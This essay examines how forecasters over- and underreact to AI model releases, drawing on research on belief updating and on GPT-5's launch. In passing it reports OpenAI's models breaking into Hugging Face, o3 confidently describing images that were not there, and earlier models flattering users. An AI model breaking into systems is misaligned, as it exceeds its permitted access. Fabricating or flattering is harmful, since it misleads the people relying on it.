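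One test for overreaction compares how much forecasts move with how much uncertainty falls, pooling many forecast histories so that luck should cancel out. Among more than three thousand forecasters of geopolitical events, forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Pooling works less well for AGI, because all the forecasters are watching the same releases and waiting for the same event. If thirty of them revise upwards in November and downwards in March, they may all have responded to one piece of misleading evidence rather than made thirty separate mistakes.

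The test also requires the event to stay the same. "AGI by the end of 2033" meets this requirement if the definition of AGI doesn't change, but "AGI within ten years" doesn't, because the deadline moves every day. A forecaster who answers casually, saying 50% one month and 58% the next without having learned anything, will also appear to move too much, though Augenblick and Rabin find that moderate noise of this kind has little effect on the result. The test can't show which releases a person misread. That requires experiments in which the researcher knows how informative the evidence is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports one such experiment and finds that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones.

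### Why median dates jump

Forecasters of AGI usually publish a date, and dates can move a long way when beliefs have hardly changed. If a forecaster raises the probability of AGI by 2033 from 50% to 56%, the median date has to move back to the point where the probability is 50% again. How far that is depends on how much probability the forecaster assigns to each year around the median:

shift in the median ≈ change in probability ÷ probability per year near the median

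A 6-point change moves the median by 1.5 years for a forecaster who assigns a probability of 4% per year, and by 3 years for one who assigns 2%. Both have learned the same amount, but the second will look twice as excitable because they were less sure about the date to begin with. The formula is an approximation and gets less accurate for large revisions, since the probability per year won't stay the same over a long stretch.

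Many forecasters have a long tail of later dates, so equally strong good and bad news move their median date by different amounts. Suppose the probability is 4% per year just before the median and 2% per year just after it. Good news worth 6 points makes the median a year and a half earlier, while equally strong bad news makes it three years later, which can look like a much bigger change of mind. Median dates therefore don't have to average out the way probabilities do. If the good and bad news are equally likely, the median will move later by nine months on average, even if the forecaster makes no error.

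The median date in an AGI forecast can move when nothing happens. If a forecaster gave AGI a 2% chance of arriving this year and it doesn't arrive, they have to move that 2% to later years. If they give each year near the median a 4% chance, the median moves about three months later. So a forecaster who keeps the same median date year after year is becoming slightly more optimistic about AI progress.

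Augenblick and Rabin show that an outsider who sees only a series of expected values, without the uncertainty around them, can't reject any pattern of revisions as irrational. Even large swings are normal if the spread of possible outcomes is wide enough. If the spread is known, the revisions can be tested again, because their squares should add up, on average, to no more than the forecast's variance. A forecaster whose dates have a standard deviation of ten years has a variance of 100 squared years, which allows about eleven revisions of three years each. This test applies to the mean date, which doesn't exist for anyone who thinks AGI may never arrive. For most published timelines, the fairest comparison is between two probabilities for the same deadline.

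### Carlsmith on predictable fear

In May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the averaging rule to public reactions to AI. He had noticed that each new model made many people more worried that AI would cause a catastrophe. Their growing worry was reasonable if they had not expected AI to improve so fast, but if they had, most of it should have come earlier.

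Carlsmith used GPT-6, which was then hypothetical, as an example. Suppose a person is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate of the risk today should be 42%. They will probably become more worried when GPT-6 arrives, but only by 8 points.

Carlsmith suspects that people instead imagine the clever model only vaguely when asked in advance, and say that the risk in that case would be 20%, which makes their overall estimate 18%. Then they see the model and jump to 50%. Such a person could lose money predictably. They would agree today that, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because they expect the ticket to be worth $20 to them. Once they see the model, they will think it is worth $50.

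A person's current probability for an event should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. They should therefore never think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. If someone at 1% thought there was a 20% chance of later being at 10%, that possibility alone would contribute 2 percentage points to the average, which is already more than 1%. So someone who gives a risk a very low probability is also claiming to be nearly certain that they will never take it seriously.

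A forecaster can expect to become more worried without breaking these limits. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of ending in a waterfall. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. There will probably be no sign, and the risk will then rise to 10%. The missing sign alone would not justify a jump to 50%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe is in a similar position, and should expect to grow somewhat more worried as AGI gets closer.

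The argument applies directly to timelines. A forecaster who expected models to keep improving at the current rate shouldn't predict AGI sooner just because the next model matches the trend. The main reply is that seeing a capability can show what a given test score is good for, which the trend in scores doesn't. Someone could have predicted the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 exactly in November 2025 and still learned something from Willison's holiday projects, because scores on single tasks hadn't shown whether a coding agent would be reliable enough to use every day.

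The early trend lines were also less clear than they look in hindsight. Another reader of *Predictable updating about AI risk* recalls an argument that circulated between 2018 and 2021. OpenAI had estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so either AGI would arrive before then or progress would soon slow down. The doubling time turned out to be roughly six to ten months, and additional computing power improved models more than the first published estimates had implied. People who became more optimistic about AI progress after seeing later models had learned that the trend could continue, which the original evidence had not established.

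The economist Basil Halperin objected to Carlsmith's argument that rational learning about a slow-moving process can take a long time and produce a run of revisions in the same direction. *Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) shows that this can explain biased and predictable errors in professional forecasts of interest rates and official US forecasts of economic growth. The forecasters in the paper's model follow Bayes' rule but don't know how the economy works. This is consistent with the averaging rule, because they can't foresee their own average revision, even though an outsider looking back at what happened can see that they erred in the same direction for years. So if a forecaster has shortened a timeline four times in a row, that is a reason to ask questions but not proof of a mistake. AI may have progressed faster than a sensible person would have guessed,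 and it may have taken several models to show it.

These replies explain some of the pattern but probably not all of it. Carlsmith reports being surprised by models whose abilities he had more or less predicted, which is hard to attribute to new information. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, written by someone who works at an AI safety organisation, describes the same reaction after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The writer had known the arguments for years and put the chance of disaster at 5–15%, but came to see a serious loss of control as the default path only after the incident. The break-in was real evidence, since it showed advanced models doing what had previously been a prediction, but the writer attributes much of the change to how vivid it was.

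Vividness can also mislead. Someone with a fear of flying will think a crash more likely once on board, but shouldn't raise their estimate in advance to match. Carlsmith generally trusts his later, closer view of AI more because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgment call. Forecasters can reduce the guesswork by writing down, before a launch, what the model might be able to do and what they would forecast in each case. If the model then matches one of the descriptions and their forecast still moves past the number they wrote beside it, either the description left something out or the launch moved the forecast more than the evidence justified.

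When two forecasts by the same person conflict, the earlier one may be the mistake. In 2021 Carlsmith put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He also gave a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, which implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems existed. He soon realised that he would be much more frightened than that if he were facing such a system, and he more than doubled his 5% estimate. By his own rule, he should have thought in 2021 that such an increase was less than 50% likely. He considers whether new evidence justified the change, but he advises saying "oops" and moving to the better number, even if it makes the old one look bad.

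## Why do people revise too much on some news and too little on other news?

*Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) describes evidence that, compared with Bayes' rule, people in laboratory experiments generally revise their beliefs too little, while investors, company managers and professional forecasters more often revise too much. Opinion about AI seems to include both errors. Commentators suggested that progress had reached a plateau within days of GPT-5's launch, while many programmers took weeks or months to recognise how good the models released in November 2025 were.

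Several recent studies try to explain when people revise too much and when they revise too little. Participants judged playing cards, basketball games and imaginary companies, so applying the results to AI model releases is an inference.

### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick and colleagues assume that people usually know which way news should move their beliefs but not how far. A good poll raises a candidate's chances, but few voters could say by how many points. Someone who could not tell how strong any signal was would treat them all as moderately strong, and so revise too much on weak news and too little on strong news. Most people have a rough idea of a signal's strength and know that it is rough, so they move their estimate of its strength towards the middle and make smaller versions of the same errors.

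In the first experiment, 500 people saw one card from a deck that a computer had picked at random. The green deck had more spades and the purple deck had more diamonds, and participants estimated how likely it was that the card came from each. The researchers varied the mix of suits so that a card could be anywhere from almost worthless as evidence to about 95% reliable. People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as informative. They switched from overreacting to underreacting when cards were about 64% reliable. Earlier experiments of this type had used signals at least 60% reliable, which helps explain why they mostly found underreaction.

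The researchers summarise the results with a curve:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The earlier estimate from launch frequency suggested that a typical launch should move a forecast by about 3.5 percentage points. If so, someone on this curve who starts at 50% will move by 4.9 points. Those extra 1.4 points per launch are enough to roughly double the sum of squared revisions, which is the measure of whether someone changes their mind too much. News that should take the same person from 50% to 90% will take them only to 83%.

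Cards are artificial, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after a series of made or missed shots. A basket usually reveals little about who will win in the first quarter but can reveal a lot in the fourth. Fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at about the point where a forecast should move from 50% to 55%, which is weaker news than the switching point for cards. A launch that should move a forecast by 3.5 points would cause overreaction according to either experiment. A launch that should move it by 6 points would cause slight overreaction according to the card results and slight underreaction according to the basketball results, so it isn't clear exactly which launches count as weak.

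People with money at stake make similar errors. Augenblick and colleagues studied more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events and two decades of prices for options on the S&P 500 index. The probabilities implied by market prices moved too much relative to the fall in uncertainty when the result was far off, and generally too little near the end. In the options market, the shift from too much to too little came about ten trading days before the contract expired.

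If AGI is still years away, a typical launch is like a basket in the first quarter, which is only weak evidence of who will win. People would probably overreact to it. As AGI gets close, individual launches may become much more informative. More worryingly, the same pattern implies that people would then react too little to the news that mattered most.

Participants in the card experiment could also buy signals, and they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones relative to what the signals were worth. Someone who reads every launch-day reaction but never looks at a year of test results may be making the same mistake.

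The theory applies only if people know whether the news is good or bad. When they don't, they tend to underreact. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 but worse than OpenAI had promised, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it was good news. The theory therefore doesn't explain why so many commentators reacted strongly to it.

### Diagnostic expectations

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer developed another explanation, called diagnostic expectations. When news makes an outcome more likely than it was before, that outcome comes to mind easily and people give it too much weight. In its simplest form:

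forecast = rational forecast + θ × latest rational revision

A person with θ at zero is rational, and a higher θ means more overreaction. Suppose someone with a θ of 0.5 is forecasting how next year's best model will score on a benchmark. The rational forecast is 60. A strong launch raises it by 6 to 66, and the person adds half of that revision and says 69. The next launch contains no news, so the rational forecast stays at 66. The latest revision is now zero, so the person also says 66. A weak launch then lowers the rational forecast to 64, and the person says 63.

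The evidence justified changes of +6, 0 and −2, but this person's forecast changed by +9, −3 and −3. The forecast fell the second time even though there was no bad news. If people think about AI this way, an ordinary model that follows an exciting one will feel like a slowdown, and some claims of a plateau may reflect only fading excitement.

Diagnostic expectations and the theory of Augenblick and colleagues both imply that people overreact to a routine launch, but they differ on strong news. The diagnostic expectations formula above exaggerates every revision by the same proportion, however strong the evidence. Augenblick and colleagues would expect people to underreact to something as informative as Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with an Anthropic model in November 2026. In principle, later forecasts could help show which is right. Forecasts that had risen too far would tend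 to fall back without bad news, and those that had risen too little would tend to keep rising. One event wouldn't be enough, because other news would also move forecasts in the meantime.

### Why individuals can overreact while their average underreacts

Economists often test for overreaction by checking whether a forecaster's revisions predict the forecaster's mistakes. They fit this equation to many past forecasts:

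outcome − forecast = a + b × revision

If people use their information well, b should be zero, because a revision should not help predict the remaining error. A positive b means people underreact, because after they raise a forecast, the outcome tends to be higher still. A negative b means they overreact, because the outcome tends to fall short of the raised forecast.

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko applied this test to the average forecast of a group and found that b was positive. Bordalo, Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Shleifer applied it to individual professional forecasters and found that b was negative for most of the economic series they studied. Both results can hold for the same forecasters.

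Suppose everyone expects a benchmark score to rise by 20 points next year, but it will actually rise by 30. Each forecaster tries the latest models privately and forms an impression. The impressions average 30, but each is so unreliable that a rational person would move only 40% of the way towards it, which makes the average rational forecast 24. Forecasters with a θ of 0.5 move 60% of the way, so their average is 26. One whose private impression was 40 overreacts by forecasting 32, when a rational forecast would be 28. But the group's average is still 4 points too low, because nobody has seen the other forecasters' impressions. In this example b is about −0.33 for individuals and +0.67 for the average.

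Averaging many forecasts helps when people have different information, because their errors partly cancel out. But much of the evidence about a model release is public. If everyone watches the same demonstration and forms the same mistaken impression, averaging won't reduce their overreaction. A crowd's forecast of AI progress is therefore likely to change too slowly when the evidence is scattered among thousands of users, as it was in the winter of 2025–26, and too sharply when most forecasters are responding to one launch event.

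This regression requires known outcomes, so nobody can run it on AGI dates, but researchers could run it on forecasts of next year's benchmark scores. A nonzero b wouldn't prove that the forecasters were irrational, though. People who are still learning how a process works can make predictable errors for years, as Farmer and colleagues found with interest rates.

### Inferring a state and forecasting an outcome

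The same person can underreact or overreact to the same evidence, depending on the question they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) told participants about an imaginary firm that was either good or bad. Its monthly share price growth varied randomly around an average of 100 if the firm was good and zero if it was bad. Participants saw one month's growth. In one part of the experiment they estimated how likely the firm was to be good, and in another they forecast the next month's growth.

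These questions have the same numerical answer, so anyone who thinks there is a 70% chance that the firm is good should forecast growth of 70. Yet when participants estimated the chance that the firm was good, 61% of their answers were underreactions and 24% were overreactions. When they forecast its growth, 40% were underreactions and 54% were overreactions.

Much of the difference came from shortcuts. When judging the firm, people left their opinion unchanged in 30% of answers. When forecasting, they did this less often, but in 20% of answers they gave exactly 100 after good news or exactly zero after bad news, as if they were certain which kind of firm it was. In another 12%, they repeated the latest month's growth as their forecast. Fan and colleagues then showed people their earlier judgments of the firm while they made the forecast. This had little effect, so forgetting those judgments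 was not the problem.

In AI, whether progress has slowed is a question about the underlying state, and the date of AGI is an outcome to forecast. After a weak launch, a person might say that one model proves little about the trend, then push back their AGI date as if the trend had ended. Forecasters can check for this by assigning a probability to each possible trend, forecasting the date under each one, and calculating the weighted average. They would need to do the arithmetic, because reminding people of their own opinion did so little in the experiment.

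### Complexity and attention

Ba and colleagues find that complexity can turn underreaction into overreaction. Their participants saw a ball drawn from one of several bags, each with a different mix of colours, and estimated the probability that it came from each bag. With two equally likely bags, people generally underreacted. With three, most people overreacted at every signal strength the researchers tried, and the overreaction kept growing as the number of bags increased to eleven.

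They attribute this to limited attention. Suppose an investment is equally likely to be one of five types, with a 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% chance of a price rise. After one rise, the probability that it is the best type should go from 20% to 28%. But people focus on the type that best fits the latest evidence and neglect the middling ones, so they raise their estimate above 28%. With only two types, there is less to neglect, and the ordinary difficulty of using the evidence has a bigger effect, so people revise too little.

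AI progress could follow more than two paths, including rapid acceleration, steady growth, a gradual slowdown and a plateau. If people behave as they did with the bags, a strong launch will draw their attention to acceleration and a weak one to a plateau, even if steady growth remains most likely in both cases. This could explain why commentary so often swings between extremes.

People's reactions also depend on what they expected. Participants in these experiments overreacted to surprising signals and underreacted to signals that confirmed what they already thought likely. Altman had promised a leap with GPT-5, so a modest improvement surprised anyone who believed him. The experiments suggest that people will underreact to a model that improves by the usual amount, because it confirms the trend.

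Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, ask which features of the news people notice. They had participants forecast a firm's profits after an unexpected change, known as a shock. Both the size of the shock and its persistence (the share of it that would remain a month later) mattered, but participants paid more attention to size.

When people neglect persistence, they fall back on whatever level seems normal to them. In the forecasting task, participants behaved as if normal persistence was 0.9 and gave the true figure a weight of 0.4. They would act as if 74% of a shock would remain after a month when the true figure was 50%, and as if 58% would remain when it was 10%. The relative error grows with time because persistence compounds. With a true persistence of 0.5, less than 2% of the shock is left after six months, but someone who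 assumes 0.74 expects 16%. Surveys of economic forecasters likewise show more overreaction at longer horizons and to changes that soon fade.

A launch makes the size of an improvement obvious, but not how long the advantage will last. Some advances carry over to every later model, while others give one company a lead that its rivals erase within weeks. These results suggest that people will overreact most to short-lived leads, and that AGI forecasts will be distorted the most because they look years ahead. The market's reaction to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 may be an example of this overreaction, though investors had other reasons to sell.

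To reduce the neglect, Bastianello and Imas drew people's attention to persistence, partly by asking them to describe one lasting and one temporary process from their own experience. People then responded better to persistence but became less sensitive to the size of the shock. The researchers also found that someone who ignores persistence can overreact more to a large shock than to a small one, so the rule that people underreact to strong signals has exceptions.

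### Slow reactions to a steady trend

Years of steady improvement are much stronger evidence than a single launch, but that evidence arrives in small pieces. Augenblick and colleagues confirmed an older finding that people react less to several signals than to one signal as strong as all of them combined. Ten modest improvements might therefore change people's minds less than one dramatic improvement that provided the same evidence.

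People may also give too little weight to what they knew before the latest news, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. In a classic experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read short descriptions of people and estimated the probability that each was an engineer. The researchers told some participants that the descriptions came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The two sets of estimates should have differed greatly, but they averaged 55% and 50%.

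Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, work out what happens if people do this every time news arrives. They change Bayes' rule by raising the old odds to a power α between 0 and 1:

new odds = (old odds)^α × likelihood ratio

Each piece of news gets its full weight at first, then less as more arrives. Suppose a person starts at 50% on whether AGI will come by a certain date and sees twenty independent strong launches, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.27. Under Bayes' rule, they reach 99%, and one equally informative weak launch then barely changes their estimate. With an α of 0.8, they reach only 77%, and the weak launch lowers that to 67%. They never become certain, however much evidence arrives, and their estimate always depends heavily on the last few launches.

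It is unclear how strong this effect is outside the laboratory. The answers about engineers and lawyers imply an α of only about 0.12. Augenblick and colleagues estimated an α between 0.94 and 0.98, which would put the person in the example at between 94% and 98% after the twenty strong launches. But their participants could see the earlier probability, and people who comment on AI launches rarely have their old forecasts in front of them. Writing forecasts down may help simply by letting people see what they predicted before.

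Exponential growth makes a steady trend even harder to judge. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people badly underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage, whether they see them in a table, a graph or a story. If AI models could complete one-hour tasks today and that length doubled every year, in ten years they could complete tasks of 1,024 hours, or about half a working year. Someone who saw the first doubling and expected another hour each year would predict 11 hours.

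People who make this mistake should be repeatedly surprised by AI progress, even if the growth rate never changes. Together with overreaction to individual launches, this suggests that forecasts will jump up and down with the news while lagging behind the trend. People can make both errors at once because reacting to a single event is a different judgment from estimating the long-run trend.

This argument assumes that AI capabilities grow exponentially, which some researchers dispute. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. On their curve, growth had already started to slow. They published this in February, before that year's breakthroughs in mathematics. They meant to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer their own forecast. If they are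 right about the data, someone who expects growth to slow is not necessarily biased.

### Experiments about AI

Researchers have asked people about AI itself in a few studies, but these don't measure how forecasts change when a model comes out. The closest is Meikle's (2018) dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, which applied the research on exponential growth to AI. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 Americans when computers would be able to do various tasks. For four tasks that computers had already done, including beating professional poker players and identifying types of cancer, the median answers ranged from 2020 to 2030. Between 5% and 15% of people said computers would never do them.

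Meikle attributes this to exponential growth bias, but the participants may not have heard the news. His next study fits his explanation less well, because it found no support for his prediction that the public would expect slower progress than experts had. The public's median date for a 50% chance of machines that could do most human jobs was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For a computer that could pass as human in an hour's typed conversation, it was 2030, compared with 2040. The experts had answered several years earlier, so the comparison isn't quite fair to them. Still, people who didn't know what AI could already do didn't predict unusually late dates for human-level AI.

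Meikle and Bryan Bonner later published two experiments on the same subject. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, people rejected the unpleasant consequences of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. Meikle thinks many people don't want AI to surpass humans and so conclude that it won't. If he is right, people who fear AI may be especially quick to accept a plateau claim because they want it to be true.

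People also seem slow to learn how good a particular AI system is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a simulation in which participants saw an AI succeed or fail at tasks and revised their estimates of its accuracy. Across 3,430 revisions, they moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Fan and colleagues found a similar underreaction when people judged whether a firm was good. These results suggest that someone using a new model at work will need to see many successes before fully recognising an improvement, which may partly explain why programmers took so long to agree about November 2025.

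Specialists can also be hard to persuade with arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with training or work experience in machine learning rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after a short reading. The readings did not significantly change how much of a priority they thought AI should be. Reading an argument is very different from watching a model do something new, so this result is weak evidence of how the same people would respond to a launch.

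Surveys of AI researchers show large changes over time, but it is hard to tell what caused them. The median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues consider it an open question whether researchers were responding to real progress or following an old habit of placing AGI about 15 to 25 years away.

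## What makes a release look like a leap or a stall?

Participants in the experiments on belief revision usually saw one isolated piece of evidence, such as a playing card or a month's growth figure. But people encounter a new AI model along with its name, its faults and months of advertising, which can make the same improvement look large or small. GPT-5's launch in August 2025 is a useful example because many of these distortions occurred at once.

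### The name

People had learned from OpenAI's earlier models to expect a large improvement with each new whole number. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could do many tasks without retraining, and GPT-4 was so good that competitors took a year to catch up, as the newsletter Understanding AI recounts. Each whole-number release had also used about 100 times more computing power for training than the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

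GPT-5 broke that pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. GPT-4.5 was probably OpenAI's first attempt at a GPT-5. It was much bigger than GPT-4, but Epoch's Josh You, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

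By then researchers had found that training a model to reason could make it perform as well as a much larger one. In Epoch's rough illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI used the new methods on a smaller model, partly because competitors left it no time to make them work on a much larger one.

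GPT-5 was therefore a poor test of whether bigger training runs still improve models. Gary Marcus nevertheless treated it as evidence that they don't lead to AGI. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported his claim that nobody with "intellectual integrity" could still believe pure scaling would get there. GPT-4.5 would have been better evidence for him, because it was a much larger model and it disappointed. But it was still an incomplete test because it had no reasoning training, and Wildeford had hoped GPT-5 would show what greater scale and reasoning training could do together.

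Understanding AI and Wildeford both say OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o1, its first reasoning model, which it announced in September 2024. GPT-5 would then have appeared 18 months after GPT-4 and been an obvious leap, and the model released in August 2025 would have had a lesser name. The technology would have been the same, but people would probably have talked far less about a plateau.

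### Progress in instalments

GPT-5's name suggested a comparison with GPT-4, but users compared it with the models they had been using the week before. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* likewise lists GPT-4o as the predecessor of GPT-5's fast model and o3 as that of its reasoning model.

Most of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had already reached the public in earlier releases. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems, Obsolete reports. OpenAI's o3 solved about 72% in December 2024, and GPT-5 solved 74.9%. The test conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-5 clearly contributed only a small part of the gain. People who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have seen a jump comparable to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the length of task a model could complete grew 25-fold from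 GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Some older tests had too little room left to show a second leap. New Scientist, which saw a slowdown, pointed to a general-knowledge test on which GPT-3 had scored 44% and GPT-4 86%. GPT-5 could gain at most 14 points on that test, so it could not have matched GPT-4's 42-point gain.

More frequent launches make each step even smaller. GPT-4 led for about a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top is about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* that smaller, more frequent steps have made progress feel slower.

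Small steps are also hard to detect by trying a model out. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough*, gives a rule for how many side-by-side comparisons it takes to have a 90% chance of detecting that people prefer one model to another:

comparisons needed ≈ 2.63 ÷ (win rate − 0.5)²

If people prefer the better of two models 56% of the time, it takes about 731 comparisons to detect the difference by Lee's rule. At that rate, someone who tries just 20 prompts on both models has a 22% chance of preferring the worse one more often and a 15% chance of a tie. Larger gaps need far fewer comparisons. Outside experts preferred GPT-5's most expensive version to its ordinary reasoning version 67.8% of the time, a difference that would take about 83 comparisons to detect. Few people make even that many before they post a verdict on launch day.

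### The broken switch

GPT-5 was several models under one name. A fast model answered most questions, a slower one reasoned about hard ones, and a program called a router chose between them. On launch day the router failed for several hours, so some hard questions went to the fast model. Altman admitted the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

GPT-5's models differed greatly. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz judged the reasoning model a substantial upgrade over o3 but the fast one not much better than GPT-4o. Two people could ask the same question, get answers from different models and draw opposite conclusions about the state of AI. ChatGPT did not clearly show them which model had answered.

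Users could often check whether the router had caused an error by choosing the reasoning model by hand. In *GPT-5 is here, and nobody is happy*, Emberton describes a child's maths problem that GPT-5 got wrong until he did this. But if a working router still sends trick questions to the fast model, that is a real limitation of the system rather than just a product fault, because recognising that a question is harder than it looks takes some intelligence.

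Even after OpenAI fixed the router, most people seldom used the better model. Altman said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers on the $20 plan from 7% to 24%. On a typical day, 93% of free users were therefore still judging GPT-5 without a reasoning model.

The presentation went badly too. OpenAI showed charts whose bars didn't match their numbers, and a demonstration game let the player jump endlessly in mid-air. The company also withdrew older models without warning, which caused the largest user backlash in its history, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Altman told reporters at that dinner that revenue from developers building on OpenAI's models had roughly doubled within 48 hours of the launch. It was in his interest to say so, but if he was right, the customers most likely to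 test a model on real work were buying more while the public complained.

Some of the anger was about a change that OpenAI regarded as an improvement, a drop in flattering replies from 14.5% to less than 6% in its own tests. People who had enjoyed the flattery, or had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, felt they had lost something.

### Promises

OpenAI spent months raising expectations for GPT-5. In February 2025 Altman said he didn't think he would be smarter than the model, and the day before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star. NDTV's *I Feel Useless* reported that he said on a podcast shortly before the launch that the model had made him feel "useless". He also compared it to the Manhattan Project, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's CEO says he's scared of GPT-5*. At the launch he likened GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with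 a doctorate, suggesting another leap as big as the last one. Elon Musk had made a similar claim a month earlier, calling his own company's model "better than PhD level in everything", as BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* notes.

If a company praises every model extravagantly, its praise carries little information about any of them. When a model falls short of that praise, we learn more about the company than about AI. Some observers try to infer a model's quality from how the company promotes it. Mowshowitz agrees with another commentator that Altman plays down impressive releases and talks up weak ones. GPT-4.5 doesn't fit that pattern, because it was a disappointment and Altman played it down when he introduced it, saying it "won't crush benchmarks".

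A forecast made before the launch is a better standard. Wildeford had predicted from the trend that GPT-5 would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes, so GPT-5 fell only slightly short of his forecast, though it fell far short of what Altman had promised.

### Gains that few people notice

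Models could already answer many everyday questions well. A more capable model can't improve much on a correct recipe conversion or a polite email, so people who use AI mostly for such things may see no progress. Altman said that chatbots are "not going to get much better", but he also said that the models themselves were still improving rapidly, so Mowshowitz takes the first remark to be about this kind of everyday use.

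A drop in errors is also hard to notice. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that, with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. If an old model gets 4% of everyday questions wrong and a new one gets 2% wrong, someone who asks ten questions a week will receive, on average, one fewer wrong answer every five weeks. They may not have recognised the old model's wrong answers either. In another OpenAI test, researchers asked about images they had removed. The o3 model confidently described the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. This is a big gain in honesty, but few users will ever ask about a missing image.

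The largest gains came in work that most people can't assess. Lovely (2025), in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, cites doctoral-level science questions. In June 2023 the best model barely beat random guessing on the hardest set, and in September 2024 o1 beat human experts. Anyone without a doctorate in the subject would have had trouble telling the two models' answers apart. Emberton compares this difficulty to visiting a 1927 physics conference and trying to say whether Einstein or Heisenberg was cleverer.

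Coding ability is easier to check, because a program either works or doesn't, but working programs don't spread on social media the way funny pictures do. Axios suggests this as one reason for the cool response to GPT-5, whose main strength was coding. OpenAI's improved image generator had gone viral a few months earlier.

### When a small gain feels like a jump

A casual user would hardly notice a model's rate of wrong answers falling from 4% to 2%, but the drop can greatly improve its results on longer work. If a job takes forty steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that errs on 4% of steps succeeds about 20% of the time, and one that errs on 2% succeeds about 45% of the time.

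Suppose a job takes a programmer four hours, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes one hour. If the agent fails, the programmer does the job as before. With the first model, the average job takes 4 hours and 13 minutes, so using the agent wastes time. With the second, it takes 3 hours and 13 minutes. The agent starts to save time once its success rate passes 25%, so the model's gradual improvement causes a sensible programmer to switch suddenly from never using it for such jobs to always using it.

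Something like this probably happened with the coding models of November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, only three points above GPT-5's score in August. Yet Willison described incremental improvement that "tips across an invisible capability line", and Karpathy thought coding agents had suddenly begun to work, partly because of the models' "long-term coherence and tenacity". OpenAI had trained Codex-Max to condense the record of its earlier work when it ran out of room, so it could finish long jobs that would previously have failed. SWE-bench Verified consists of separate, fairly short repairs, so it would capture little of that benefit.

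Some of the suddenness may have come from when people tried the models rather than from the models themselves. Willison reached his verdict after a holiday that gave him time to experiment, and enthusiastic reports encourage other people to try again. The models really were useful, but that isn't good evidence that AI had begun to improve faster, because even steady improvement crosses a fixed threshold suddenly.

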